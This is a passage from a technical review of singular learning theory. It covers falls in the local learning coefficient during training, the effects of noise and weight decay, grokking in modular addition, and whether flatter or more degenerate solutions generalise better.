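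This model predicts a single number, so p is 1 at its output, and setting g to zero there does not reduce complexity in the output layer itself. Any reduction must come from earlier weights that write to the ignored components, or from normalisation layers that feed many weights. The collapse later spread to such normalisation layers, especially the one before the first attention layer.

Other parts of the model also became more rigid. Some attention heads began attending to the same positions regardless of the input, so any weights that only process the ignored positions can change without affecting the output. The embedding, which converts each input and output into internal activations, almost lost one of its five dimensions. That dimension ended up explaining 2.9% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 24% for each of the others. It began to shrink while the LLC was still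 rising, and the LLC then rose more slowly.

All of these arguments require weights to reach exactly zero, but many only became small. Hoogland and colleagues say it is unclear how small is small enough, and that other changes may also have lowered the LLC.

The training conditions leave several possible causes for the collapse. Training used no weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units), so Hoogland and colleagues describe the collapse as implicit regularisation, a preference for simpler solutions that comes from the optimiser or the model itself. Every target contained fresh random noise, so gradient noise could not disappear as it does when a network fits a fixed dataset exactly. The learning rate rose until step 250,000 and then fell, and most of the drop in the LLC happened during the rise. Both facts fit an explanation based on gradient noise.

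However, the model was trained with Adam, whose drift differs from that of SGD, and its loss on typical sequences was still falling. The simplification may therefore have helped lower the loss, in which case the ordinary gradient could have caused it. Distinguishing this from an effect of noise would require runs that differ only in the amount of noise.

### Could the estimator have produced the fall?

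Hoogland and colleagues made most of their measurements when neither transformer was at a minimum of the loss. They obtained stable estimates with a strong pull towards the current parameters, but they regard it as an open problem why the method works away from a minimum.

A strong pull also makes the estimate depend on curvature. In the settings reported for the regression model, the pull has about the same weight as the gradient of the loss, so it acts like an extra curvature of 1 in every direction. A quadratic direction would contribute 0.5 to the estimate without the pull, but with it contributes 0.45 for a curvature of 10, 0.25 for a curvature of 1 and 0.05 for a curvature of 0.1. Flattening alone could therefore lower the estimate substantially.

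Hoogland and colleagues also sampled at a higher temperature than the theory prescribes. They replaced n/log n with m/log m, where m is the batch size. For the language model this lowers the factor from about 324,000 to 22, so the estimate describes the landscape on a much coarser scale.

Comparing the estimated LLC with the Hessian partly addresses the concern about curvature. In the regression model, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues began to fall at about step 20,000, while the estimated LLC was still rising. Both then fell together for a while. From about step 120,000 the Hessian measures rose again, but the estimated LLC kept falling until step 320,000. A change in the steepest directions therefore can't explain all of the LLC's fall.

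The Hessian measures also missed three of the four stage boundaries. But steep directions dominate these measures, whereas each direction adds at most 1/2 to the LLC estimate. If many shallow directions became shallower, the estimate could fall while the Hessian trace rose. The results are good evidence that the regression model became less sensitive to many of its parameters, but weaker evidence that the exact LLC fell.

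### Why theory did not predict these falls

Hoogland and colleagues say that current theories of how networks develop do not account for these falls in complexity. Saddle-to-saddle learning describes increasing complexity, as does the usual Bayesian account, in which more data favours solutions with lower loss even if their local learning coefficient (LLC) is higher.

Free energy does not easily explain a fall in the LLC at constant loss. A lower LLC at the same loss would lower the free energy, so the Bayesian posterior should already favour the simpler solution, however much data there is. Unless smaller terms in the formula matter, the posterior would never have been concentrated around the more complex solution.

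A network may reach the complex solution first, in which case some part of the training process must move it to the simpler one. Hoogland and colleagues leave a full explanation of these stages as an open problem.

### When one solution replaces another

Models can also change from one solution to another late in training without becoming simpler. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of regression problem but drew the rules from a limited set. When the set was of intermediate size, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression, a general method that fits a line to the examples in the context while keeping its coefficients small. Later they specialised in the rules from the training set.

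Carroll and colleagues explain this by a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, and support this with LLC measurements. They argue that training favours the general solution early because it is simpler, and later favours the specialised solution because it has a lower loss, so complexity rises as the model specialises. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, by contrast, the LLC fell as the model became less reliable on unusual inputs. We therefore cannot tell whether a model is becoming more general just from whether its LLC rises or falls.

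Masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words, provide an example of complexity rising and then falling. According to Hoogland and colleagues, Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that two measures of complexity spiked when attention heads began to reflect the grammatical structure of sentences. The measures were the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters, and the intrinsic dimension of the model's embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary.

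Hoogland and colleagues cite this as a precedent for simplification during training, but it is only indirect evidence about degeneracy. The Fisher information, unlike the exact LLC, depends on the scale of the curvature, and the intrinsic dimension describes a model's internal activations, not the set of parameters that fit equally well.

Complexity fell in both of Hoogland and colleagues' transformers, but neither had a fixed dataset to fit first. Research on falls that begin only after a network fits its training examples has focused mainly on grokking, where performance on new data improves long after training accuracy is perfect.

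### Changing the step size, batch size and momentum

If gradient noise favours degenerate solutions, changing the strength of the noise should change the LLC. Lau and colleagues tested this with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They varied one setting at a time, trained with five random starts for each value, and estimated the LLC at regular intervals.

| Setting varied | Values | Other settings | Steps | Lower LLC with |
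|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 | Larger steps |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Step size 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 | Smaller batches |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Step size 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 | More momentum |

In each case, the settings that gave a lower LLC also gave higher test accuracy. Lau and colleagues repeated the step-size and batch-size experiments with momentum of 0.9 and reached very similar conclusions. All of these results are in the direction the noise theory predicts.

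The experiments on step size and momentum do not isolate the effect of noise, however, because both settings also change how far training progresses. In the same number of steps, a step size of 0.2 covers 40 times as much gradient descent as a step size of 0.005. Raising momentum from 0 to 0.9 has roughly the effect of a tenfold increase in step size.

Further training progress can lower the LLC estimate by itself. The networks were trained with cross-entropy loss, whose curvature shrinks as a network becomes more confident in correct answers, and flatter directions add less to the estimate. A longer run without noise might therefore show some of the same decrease.

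The batch-size experiment provides the most direct evidence here that gradient noise affects the complexity of the final network. Every run used the same step size and number of steps, so gradient descent without noise would have progressed equally far in all of them. The variance of the gradient noise is about 64 times larger with batches of 16 than with batches of 1,024, and the LLC was lower with small batches.

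This evidence has limits too. Training loss reached zero in most but not all runs, and a network that has not finished fitting may have a low LLC because it is still at an earlier stage. The labels were also fixed, so the gradient noise faded as the loss approached zero. Much of the difference between batch sizes may therefore have arisen before the networks fitted their data.

Lau and colleagues also varied the strength of an explicit penalty on the squared size of the weights. Stronger penalties led to lower LLCs, both with and without momentum. They left the penalty out of the loss when they estimated the LLC, so the curvature that the penalty adds does not directly explain the result.

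A further experiment compared SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to minimise the local free energy. Each optimiser trained a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters on MNIST 80 times, always on the same data. Entropy-SGD found solutions with lower estimated LLCs, although both sets of estimates were around 1,000. The sampling chains behind these estimates had only 400 steps and were pulled strongly towards the trained parameters, so the comparison between optimisers is more reliable than the estimates themselves. It suggests that, at these settings, a gradient-based method could find simpler solutions than the ones where ordinary SGD stopped.

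## Is grokking a move from a complex solution to a simpler one?

In grokking, a network classifies all its training examples correctly early in training but does badly on new ones, and its test accuracy jumps only much later. Power and colleagues discovered this in small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks.

The standard task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 53 there are 2,809 possible pairs, and a typical experiment trains on 40% of them and tests on the rest.

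The two transformers in the previous section were still learning when their LLC began to fall. Grokking is the cleanest known case of a network changing after it has fit its training data, because the dataset is fixed and training accuracy stays at its maximum during the change. The loss can still be positive at perfect accuracy. For example, if the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, a network that outputs 0.6 for the right answer and 0.1 for each wrong one is always correct but has a positive squared error. The ordinary gradient can therefore keep changing a network long after it gets every training example right.

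### The LLC peaks, then falls

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC through grokking in a two-layer network. Each of its 1,024 hidden units adds a number for input *a* to a number for input *b* and squares the sum. The 53 outputs are weighted sums of these squares. They trained the network from 100 random starts with squared error, batches of 128, a step size of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.00001.

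Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately and hardly changed while test accuracy rose sharply. The estimated LLC, computed using only the training data, rose to a peak and then declined. The same pattern appeared with other values of p, other widths, and other step sizes and weight decays.

A drift towards simpler solutions would produce this phase of falling complexity. However, the LLC first rose while training accuracy was already perfect, so complexity did not fall steadily from the moment the network fitted its data.

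The trace of the Hessian followed the LLC for most of the run. Both peaked before test accuracy jumped, then fell. After test accuracy levelled off, the LLC fell further to a plateau while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network's internal representation while the directions still in use became steeper.

The split shows that the late fall in the LLC was not just a fall in total curvature. It does not show that any direction became strictly degenerate, because flattening alone can lower the estimate. For example, if one curvature rises from 10 to 20 while ten others fall from 0.1 to 0.01, the trace rises from 11 to 20.1. At the reported sampler settings, the estimate still falls from 2.4 to 0.8, even though every curvature remains positive.

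### Do the formulas rank the generalising solution lower?

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC of each kind of solution in terms of K, the number of hidden units. They model the memorising solution as one in which the incoming weights keep their random starting values and only the outgoing weights are trained. For the generalising solution, they count both sets of weights.

| Solution | Weights counted | LLC | Value for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
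|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | Outgoing | ½p(2p − 1) | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, upper bound | Outgoing | ½pK | 27,136 |
| Generalising | Both | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

The formulas give the generalising solution the higher LLC, which is the opposite of what the paper argues. This holds for any choice of sizes, because the generalising value is always almost three times the upper bound for memorising.

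The memorising value is at its upper bound here. A hidden unit computes (u + v)², where u depends on a and v on b, and this square contains the product uv. Combinations of such products can give any table of values for the 2,809 pairs, so 1,024 random units are independent of one another.

The LLC value for the generalising solution is high because the calculation assumes almost no degeneracy. Each hidden unit has 106 incoming and 53 outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by a nonzero number and dividing the outgoing weights by its square doesn't change the network's output. This removes one of the unit's 159 directions, and the remaining 158 give an LLC of half that number, 79 per unit. Every solution has this scaling freedom, so it cannot make the generalising solution simpler than the others.

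Cullen and colleagues call the result a generic reference value and note that a trained network may be more degenerate. If only some of the units are distinct and nonzero, the same formula applies with their number in place of K. For its value to fall below 27,136, the generalising network could have at most 343 such units, so about two-thirds of its hidden units would have to be redundant.

The generic value is also too high for this task, because the derivation treats the input as an arbitrary vector of 106 numbers. The loss depends only on 53 outputs for each of 2,809 pairs, or 148,877 numbers. On a smooth part of the zero-loss set, the LLC cannot exceed half of this, about 74,400. The estimates use the roughly 1,124 training pairs, for which the limit is about 29,800. Most exact fits to the training pairs would have an LLC near this limit, whether they generalise or not. A lower LLC after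 grokking must therefore come from redundancy or other special structure that the formulas leave out.

Cullen and colleagues tested the formula for the generalising solution and found that the final LLC grows linearly with both p and K. The upper bound for the memorising solution is also linear in both, so this growth is not evidence that either solution is simpler. The evidence that complexity falls during grokking comes from the measured LLC curves.

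### Memorising gets more expensive with more data

An earlier experiment supports the ranking better. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, compared networks that had learned modular addition with networks of the same design trained on a random operation. The random operation gave the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a) but otherwise followed no rule, so the networks could only memorise it.

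For modular addition, the estimated LLC was close to 8p. For the random operation, it was close to 0.8p² plus a constant, at least up to p = 25, where 0.8p² is the number of training examples. At p = 25, this gives 200 for the generalising network and 500, plus the constant, for the memorising one. This makes sense if a network must store each memorised answer separately but only has to represent the p numbers when it uses a rule.

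By these fits, memorising is simpler when p is below 10 and more complex when p is above 10. But the experiment compares solutions to two different tasks, whereas grokking involves a memorising and a generalising solution to the same training set.

The two sets of measurements also differ on how the LLC changes with network width. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that the LLC of generalising networks grew only slightly with network size, and for p = 53 it varied by only about 10% between networks that had learned four to seven copies of the addition mechanism. Cullen and colleagues found that it grew in proportion to width. The architectures and sampler settings differed, so we cannot tell which result is more typical.

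Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the LLC during training and reported that it tracked the test loss. Their networks generalised early, so the plateau between fitting and generalising was short. A reader of the post objected that the LLC began to rise more sharply around the time the test loss fell, and that the falling training loss could explain the sharper rise. Their result is therefore weaker evidence of simplification after fitting than the 100-seed experiment.

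*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested whether the change in free energy could predict how long a network takes to grok. Grokking occurred in 168 of 500 runs with p = 53. In those runs, the change in free energy was related to grokking time in the expected direction but explained little of the variation. The free energy difference may indicate which solution Bayesian learning favours, but it does little to predict when training reaches that solution.

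The same paper reports the reverse ranking on a regression task with a sinusoidal target. A wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower LLC than a linear model built from sine and cosine terms, which generalised. The two models had different architectures, so this does not contradict the results on modular addition, but it shows that we cannot use a low LLC to identify the generalising solution when we compare different kinds of model.

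### How the generalising solution replaces the memorised one

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what a small transformer learns when it groks addition modulo 113. For each of a handful of frequencies, the transformer represents every number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how two-layer networks learn such features.

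Knowing the mechanism allowed Nanda and colleagues to measure its growth separately from memorisation. They divided training into three stages:

- For about the first 1,400 steps, the network memorises the training pairs.
- Until about step 9,400, the trigonometric mechanism forms, but test performance remains poor because the memorised answers still interfere.
- Until about step 14,000, the network removes the memorised part. Test accuracy jumps during this clean-up stage.

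The jump in test accuracy is therefore a late sign of a gradual change, during which the network contains both solutions for thousands of steps. This may also explain the LLC's peak, since containing both solutions requires more parameters to have precise values than containing one. Nanda and colleagues did not measure the LLC, so this remains a guess.

Weight decay is the likely cause of the clean-up in this experiment. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with a step size of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. In addition to the gradient update, each step multiplied every weight by 0.999, which would shrink an unneeded weight to about 1% of its size over the 4,600 steps of the clean-up. They computed every gradient on the full training set, so batch noise could not have contributed.

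### Why weight decay favours the rule

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why weight decay should remove the memorised part and keep the rule. They use "circuit" to mean a mechanism inside a network, and call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally large logits (the raw scores for each class) with smaller weights. Larger logits for the right answers reduce the cross-entropy loss, while larger weights increase the weight decay penalty. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit, which computes the rule, and weakening the one that memorises.

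On this account, grokking needs a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simple model with two fixed lookup tables, a generalising one that was correct everywhere and a memorising one that was correct only on the training data. Training could adjust the strength of each table. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell late and the total weight norm fell with it. When it was less efficient, test loss stayed high. When both tables were equally fast to learn, test loss fell without a delay.

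The number of layers affects whether one circuit replaces the other completely. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. With three layers, a circuit of strength 8 therefore needs 4 times the squared weight norm of a circuit of strength 1. Two equally efficient circuits of strength 4 together need about 5 times as much, so one strong circuit has a smaller squared norm than a mixture. With one layer, the mixture has the smaller squared norm, because it needs 32 times as much as a circuit of strength 1, while the single strong circuit needs 64 times as much.

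The memorising circuit must change with almost every new training example, so its efficiency falls as the dataset grows, while the generalising circuit's efficiency should stay the same. Varma and colleagues predicted a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and confirmed two consequences experimentally. Near this size, test accuracy rose late and only partially, reaching 83% in one example. When they continued training a network that had already grokked on a much smaller dataset, it returned to memorising and its test accuracy collapsed.

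This reversal, called ungrokking, is strong evidence that the preference depends on the amount of data. It also shows that the clean-up did not permanently destroy the network's ability to memorise. Relearning the training answers would have been much harder if all the spare units had reached the settings, described earlier, that gradient descent cannot leave.

Efficiency concerns the size of the weights, while the LLC concerns how precisely they must be set. Clean-up lowers the LLC only if removing the memorised part leaves some weights free to vary.

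### Measuring the change by compression

Compression gives separate evidence that networks become simpler when they grok. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how small a file they could compress a network's weights into. Most of the detail in the raw weights comes from random initialization and training noise, so they first coarsened the weights, keeping the change in training loss below a fixed tolerance, and then compressed the result. The file size is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the coarsened weights.

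At every tolerance tested, the compressed size of networks that grokked rose during memorisation and fell as test accuracy improved. In networks trained without regularisation, the size rose and stayed high, and test accuracy never improved.

The match with the LLC curve is encouraging because the LLC depends on how the loss changes near the solution, while file size also reflects patterns in the weights themselves. But the result does not show that networks simplify on their own, because the regularisation that DeMoss and colleagues introduced penalises the effective number of dimensions that the weight matrices use, which directly makes them easier to compress.

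Their method also adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights each time it computes the loss. If the noise has standard deviation δ, this raises the average loss by about δ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, which penalises sharpness. Ordinary batch noise does not necessarily have this effect.

### Weight decay, batch noise or slow learning?

These experiments show that networks can become simpler as they grok, but three processes could be responsible. Weight decay could shrink weights the network no longer uses. Batch noise could move the parameters towards more degenerate solutions, as in the slow-drift theory. Or the network could first fit the data with the features it started with and then slowly learn better ones, because doing so still lowers the training loss.

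Grokking does not require batch noise, since Nanda and colleagues' transformer grokked without it. This counts against Millidge's (2022) early proposal that grokking happens when training moves randomly among solutions that fit the training data. Noise may still contribute in runs that use small batches.

Grokking does not require weight decay either. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) observed it in a two-layer network with squared units and squared error, trained by plain gradient descent without any regularisation. The experiment used neither batch noise nor weight decay, and its network was nearly the same as the one Cullen and colleagues used. Gromov adds that regularisation, such as weight decay, and adaptive optimisers make grokking faster and reduce the amount of data it needs.

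The remaining explanation for such runs is slow feature learning. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar et al., 2023) studied a two-layer network that learns a polynomial by plain gradient descent without regularisation. At first the network's hidden features barely changed, and it fitted the training data much as a linear model with fixed features would. Later the features aligned with the target, and the test loss fell. The training loss was low by then but not zero, so its gradient could still drive the change without any drift along the zero-loss set.

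Slow feature learning does not necessarily make a network simpler. Learning a new feature can raise the LLC, as it does in deep linear networks. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo et al., 2025) reports that the weight norm often grows in networks that generalise without weight decay. Grokking therefore does not always lead to smaller weights, although it may in the setting that Varma and colleagues describe.

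Many networks fail to grok without regularisation, and *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) traces one cause to rounding errors. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its logits, without changing any prediction. When the correct logit exceeds the others by about 17, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sum in the loss so that the probability of the correct class becomes exactly 1. The part of the gradient that comes from the correct class then disappears, and learning can stop before the network generalises.

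Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly, and networks then grokked without regularisation. They also found that removing the part of each gradient that only rescales the weights made networks generalise quickly. Weight decay in these networks had therefore been preventing a numerical failure as well as favouring efficient circuits. The same failure might explain why DeMoss and colleagues' unregularised networks never generalised, so their result does not prove that explicit pressure towards simplicity is essential.

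The cause of the fall in LLC is harder to identify in Cullen and colleagues' experiment, which used both batch noise and weight decay. A larger step size shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak LLC. They regard these results as consistent with a bias away from complex solutions, but larger steps also speed up ordinary learning and strengthen weight decay at each step.

The strength of the weight decay in that experiment also depends on how the optimiser applies it. Under plain SGD or AdamW, a step size of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.00001 would shrink an unused weight by less than 0.1% over 100,000 passes through the data, far too little for a clean-up like the one Nanda and colleagues describe. If Adam instead receives weight decay as part of the gradient, Adam's rescaling of that gradient can make the decay much stronger once the gradient of the loss is small.

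One way to help settle the question would be to repeat the 100-seed experiment with full batches and no weight decay, then with batch noise and weight decay each added separately. Gromov's result suggests that the network could still grok without either. If its LLC also fell, neither would be necessary for the fall.

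## Do more degenerate solutions generalise better?

Even if training moves networks towards degenerate solutions, those solutions may not predict new data better. Watanabe proved a link between the LLC and prediction error for Bayesian averages over many parameter settings, but for single trained networks we have only experiments, and most of these measured sharpness instead of the LLC.

### The theorem for Bayesian prediction

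A Bayesian learner predicts a new example by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this average gives to the correct answer. If the model can represent the true source of the data, then after n examples the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

λ/n.

Furman and Lau credit the theorem to Watanabe. λ is the lowest LLC among the parameter settings that match the truth. To apply the theorem to one such solution, we can restrict the prior to a small region around it. If nothing in that region is more degenerate, λ is that solution's LLC.

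The λ/n comes from the free energy formula. If Z_n is the total posterior weight before normalisation, then Z_{n+1}/Z_n is the probability that the Bayesian average gives to the next example, so the loss on that example is F_{n+1} − F_n. On average, F_n is about nL₀ + λ log n, where L₀ is the lowest population loss, so one more example adds about L₀ + λ/n.

With 10,000 examples, the excess loss is 0.005 nats per example for an LLC of 50 and 0.004 for an LLC of 40. (A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms.) The difference of 0.001 nats corresponds to the solution with the lower LLC giving the correct answer a probability about 0.1% higher. Over the first 10,000 examples, the differences add up to about 10 · log 10,000, or 92 nats.

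Bayesian learning can favour a region that predicts worse than another. In an earlier example, the simpler of two regions had a loss 0.001 higher and an LLC 10 lower, and it had more posterior mass until n reached about 117,000. But it predicts better only while 10/n is greater than 0.001, or until n reaches 10,000. Between n = 10,000 and about 117,000, the posterior favours the simpler region even though it predicts worse.

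### What the theorem does not cover

SGD produces one parameter setting, not an average, and the error of a single setting can depend on more than the LLC. Suppose a model predicts y = wx, where the inputs have mean square 1. The model's noise variance is fixed at 1, but the true variance of the noise in the targets is v. The LLC is 1/2 for every v. The table gives the expected excess loss for three ways of predicting.

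| Real noise variance v | Bayesian average | One random draw from the posterior | Best fit to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5/n | 0.5/n | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5/n | 1/n | 0.5/n |
| 4 | 0.5/n | 2.5/n | 2/n |

Only the Bayesian average has an error of λ/n in every row. The best fit has an error of v/(2n), where v is the ratio of the gradient noise's variance to the curvature. Takeuchi's information criterion, a classical correction for models that do not match the truth, uses the same ratio.

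A simplified version of this ratio does not reliably predict how well neural networks generalise. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) compared it with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on test and training data, in four kinds of small network. The rank correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.28. The paper reports a high correlation when there are many parameters per training example.

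The theorem may also fail when the model cannot represent the truth. Lau and colleagues describe a weaker condition that is enough for much of the theory, and the example above satisfies it. The condition requires, among other things, that all the best parameter settings make the same predictions. If two functions approximate the truth equally well, chance variation in the data can shift the posterior from one to the other, and the error may not follow λ/n. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

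The theorem also applies only if new examples come from the same source as the training examples. If every training photograph of a cow shows grass, a network can classify cows by shape or by background. The theorem does not establish which method will work for photographs of cows on a beach.

The theorem also does not explain why two networks with more parameters than examples can both have zero training loss while one has a population loss of 0.1 and the other 0.5. It describes the extra error λ/n on top of L₀, not differences in L₀. With 50,000 examples, the LLCs would have to differ by 20,000 for λ/n to account for a difference of 0.4.

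### Why should the low-LLC function be the right one?

Joar Skalse, a co-author of Mingard's work comparing SGD with Bayesian sampling, made a related objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He argues that more of the functions that fit a training set generalise badly than well, so we need to know why networks find the good ones. The answer depends on which functions the architecture makes easy to represent. Watanabe's theorems hold for a very broad class of models, including some whose low-LLC functions would generalise badly, so the theorems cannot explain by themselves why neural networks generalise from limited data.

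Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree up to four. One parameter is the constant term, a product of two others is the coefficient of x, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The only data point is (1, 1). Skalse argues that the model would tend to learn x⁴ rather than a simpler function, because the parameters that give x⁴ can be varied in more directions without changing the function.

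This ranking does not follow from the standard definition of the LLC. If the data determine all five coefficients, each coefficient imposes one condition, and the LLC is 5/2 whether the true function is x⁴ or the constant 1. The multiplicity reaches 11 for the constant and only 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. The single data point imposes only one condition, so the LLC is 1/2 at every solution.

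The general objection does not depend on this example. The one-parameter model in the first section, in which a random lookup table has a lower LLC than the identity function, is a correct example of the same problem. Lau and colleagues, who built that model partly in response to Skalse, agree that a bias towards low LLC would not by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions, because the LLC measures simplicity relative to the model.

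Daniel Murfet, another author of the LLC paper, replied to Skalse by separating two questions. The first is how models with so many parameters can generalise at all, when classical theory penalises every parameter. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, provided that its assumptions hold and SGD resembles Bayesian sampling closely enough. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on natural data, which he says the theory is far from resolving. Skalse agreed that this was exactly his criticism.

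Murfet still sees some progress on the second question. For a random draw from the posterior, he gives the expected loss as

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the loss on individual examples varies across the posterior. (In the table above, ν is v/2.) We then need to explain why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data. This is a more precise question, but it leaves the hardest part, the size of L₀, where it was.

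Another reply called the polynomial example pathological and suggested that the LLC and Kolmogorov complexity are reasonably well correlated in practice. Skalse thinks this correlation almost certainly holds for neural networks, but says it is an extra assumption that does not follow from the theorems.

Skalse's own explanation is that simple functions occupy exponentially more of a network's parameter space than complex ones, and that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the parameter settings that fit the training data. The random-sampling experiments described earlier support the first claim better than the second. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replies that this explanation can count as part of singular learning theory, since it too concerns learning in singular models.

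Vaintrob raises a separate problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The asymptotic formulas are exact only as n goes to infinity, and in models with many parameters the error at realistic n could be very large. So even a neural network that learned by Bayesian inference might not have an excess loss close to λ/n.

### Early evidence on sharpness

Researchers compared flatness with test performance long before they could estimate the LLC. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar and colleagues (2016) studied why networks trained with large batches do worse on new data. They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the trained parameters for the largest rise in loss. For one convolutional network, a search along 100 random directions gave a sharpness of about 6 after small-batch training and 73 after large-batch training.

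Keskar and colleagues also tried several ways to improve large-batch training. These methods narrowed the generalisation gap, but the minima remained relatively sharp. So even in this early work, test performance could improve without a comparable change in sharpness.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than forty measures predicted the generalisation gap across thousands of convolutional networks. Some sharpness-based measures were among the best predictors, while many measures based on the size of the weights did badly.

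*Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (2022) reports a similar study of 2,916 ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks differed in width, skip connections, batch normalisation, momentum, learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The best measure averaged the loss over Gaussian changes to the weights, much as the LLC estimator averages it over sampled changes. The paper counts a Kendall correlation above 0.35 as strong and reports that some sharpness measures exceed this.

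Kendall's correlation τ measures how often two rankings put pairs of networks in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. A value of 0.35 means they agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

### When the correlation changes sign

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) found that the correlation between sharpness and generalisation can depend on how sharpness is defined. Standard sharpness allows changes of the same size to every weight. Adaptive sharpness scales each change to the size of the weight, so rescaling a ReLU network does not affect it. The table gives Kendall correlations between sharpness and generalisation for ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The ranges cover different sizes of change, and CIFAR-10-C is the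 test set with corrupted images.

| Sharpness measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, average rise in loss | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Standard, worst rise in loss | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| Adaptive, average rise in loss | −0.50 to −0.31 | −0.53 to −0.31 |
| Adaptive, worst rise in loss | −0.42 to −0.17 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

On the same networks, the correlation between sharpness and generalisation changes sign when the definition of sharpness removes the effect of rescaling, so the two definitions cannot both support the idea that flatter solutions generalise better. Andriushchenko and colleagues also examined large image models and fine-tuned language models. They conclude that sharpness correlates with training settings such as the learning rate, which may help or harm generalisation depending on the task.

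*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports a small experiment in which lower sharpness coincided with higher test accuracy on one dataset and lower test accuracy on another. On MNIST, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.05 lowered the paper's sharpness measure from about 73,000 to 168 and raised test accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered sharpness, but test accuracy fell from 80.7% to 60.9%. The paper attributes this fall to unstable training at the larger rate and argues that the measure is reliable only once training has converged. Each figure comes from one random start.

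Regularisation can also break the pattern. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds that networks trained with regularisation tend to end at sharper points than those trained without it. It links the extra sharpness to tighter decision boundaries. On this view, some functions need a sharp solution because their outputs have to change quickly between nearby inputs.

Sharpness is harder to measure in transformers than in ReLU networks because transformers have more symmetries. Attention weights depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so we can multiply one by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the other. Adaptive sharpness does not account for all such changes. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) measures sharpness in a space that treats all such equivalent parameter settings as one point. It reports strong correlations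 with generalisation for transformers on image and text classification, where earlier measures had given weak ones.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) also claims that a new measure correlates strongly with generalisation. Its CIFAR experiments combine three learning rates, three batch sizes and five weight-decay strengths, for both SGD and Adam. These newer measures may be better than the old ones, but a measure can do well in such a test by reflecting which training settings produced a network, without explaining why those settings help.

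Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, found that sharpness tracked the generalisation gap on two networks as batch size varied. The paper also reports that plain Hessian statistics depend on the coordinates used for the weights, while curvature measured in terms of the network's function does not. Differences in Hessian sharpness between optimisers may therefore partly reflect the choice of coordinates.

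### Proofs for and against flat minima

PAC-Bayes bounds are the main theoretical argument that flat solutions generalise better. They give an upper limit on the test error of a network after we add random noise to its weights. If the solution is flat, we can add a lot of noise without spoiling the fit, so we don't need to specify the weights as precisely.

For example, suppose a model has n = 50,000 training examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and weights whose squared length is 1,000. If we add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the weights and use a prior centred on zero with the same variance, the training loss rises by about σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, and the bound adds a penalty of about √(1,000/(4nσ²)). If we allow the training loss to rise by 0.1, we get the following figures.

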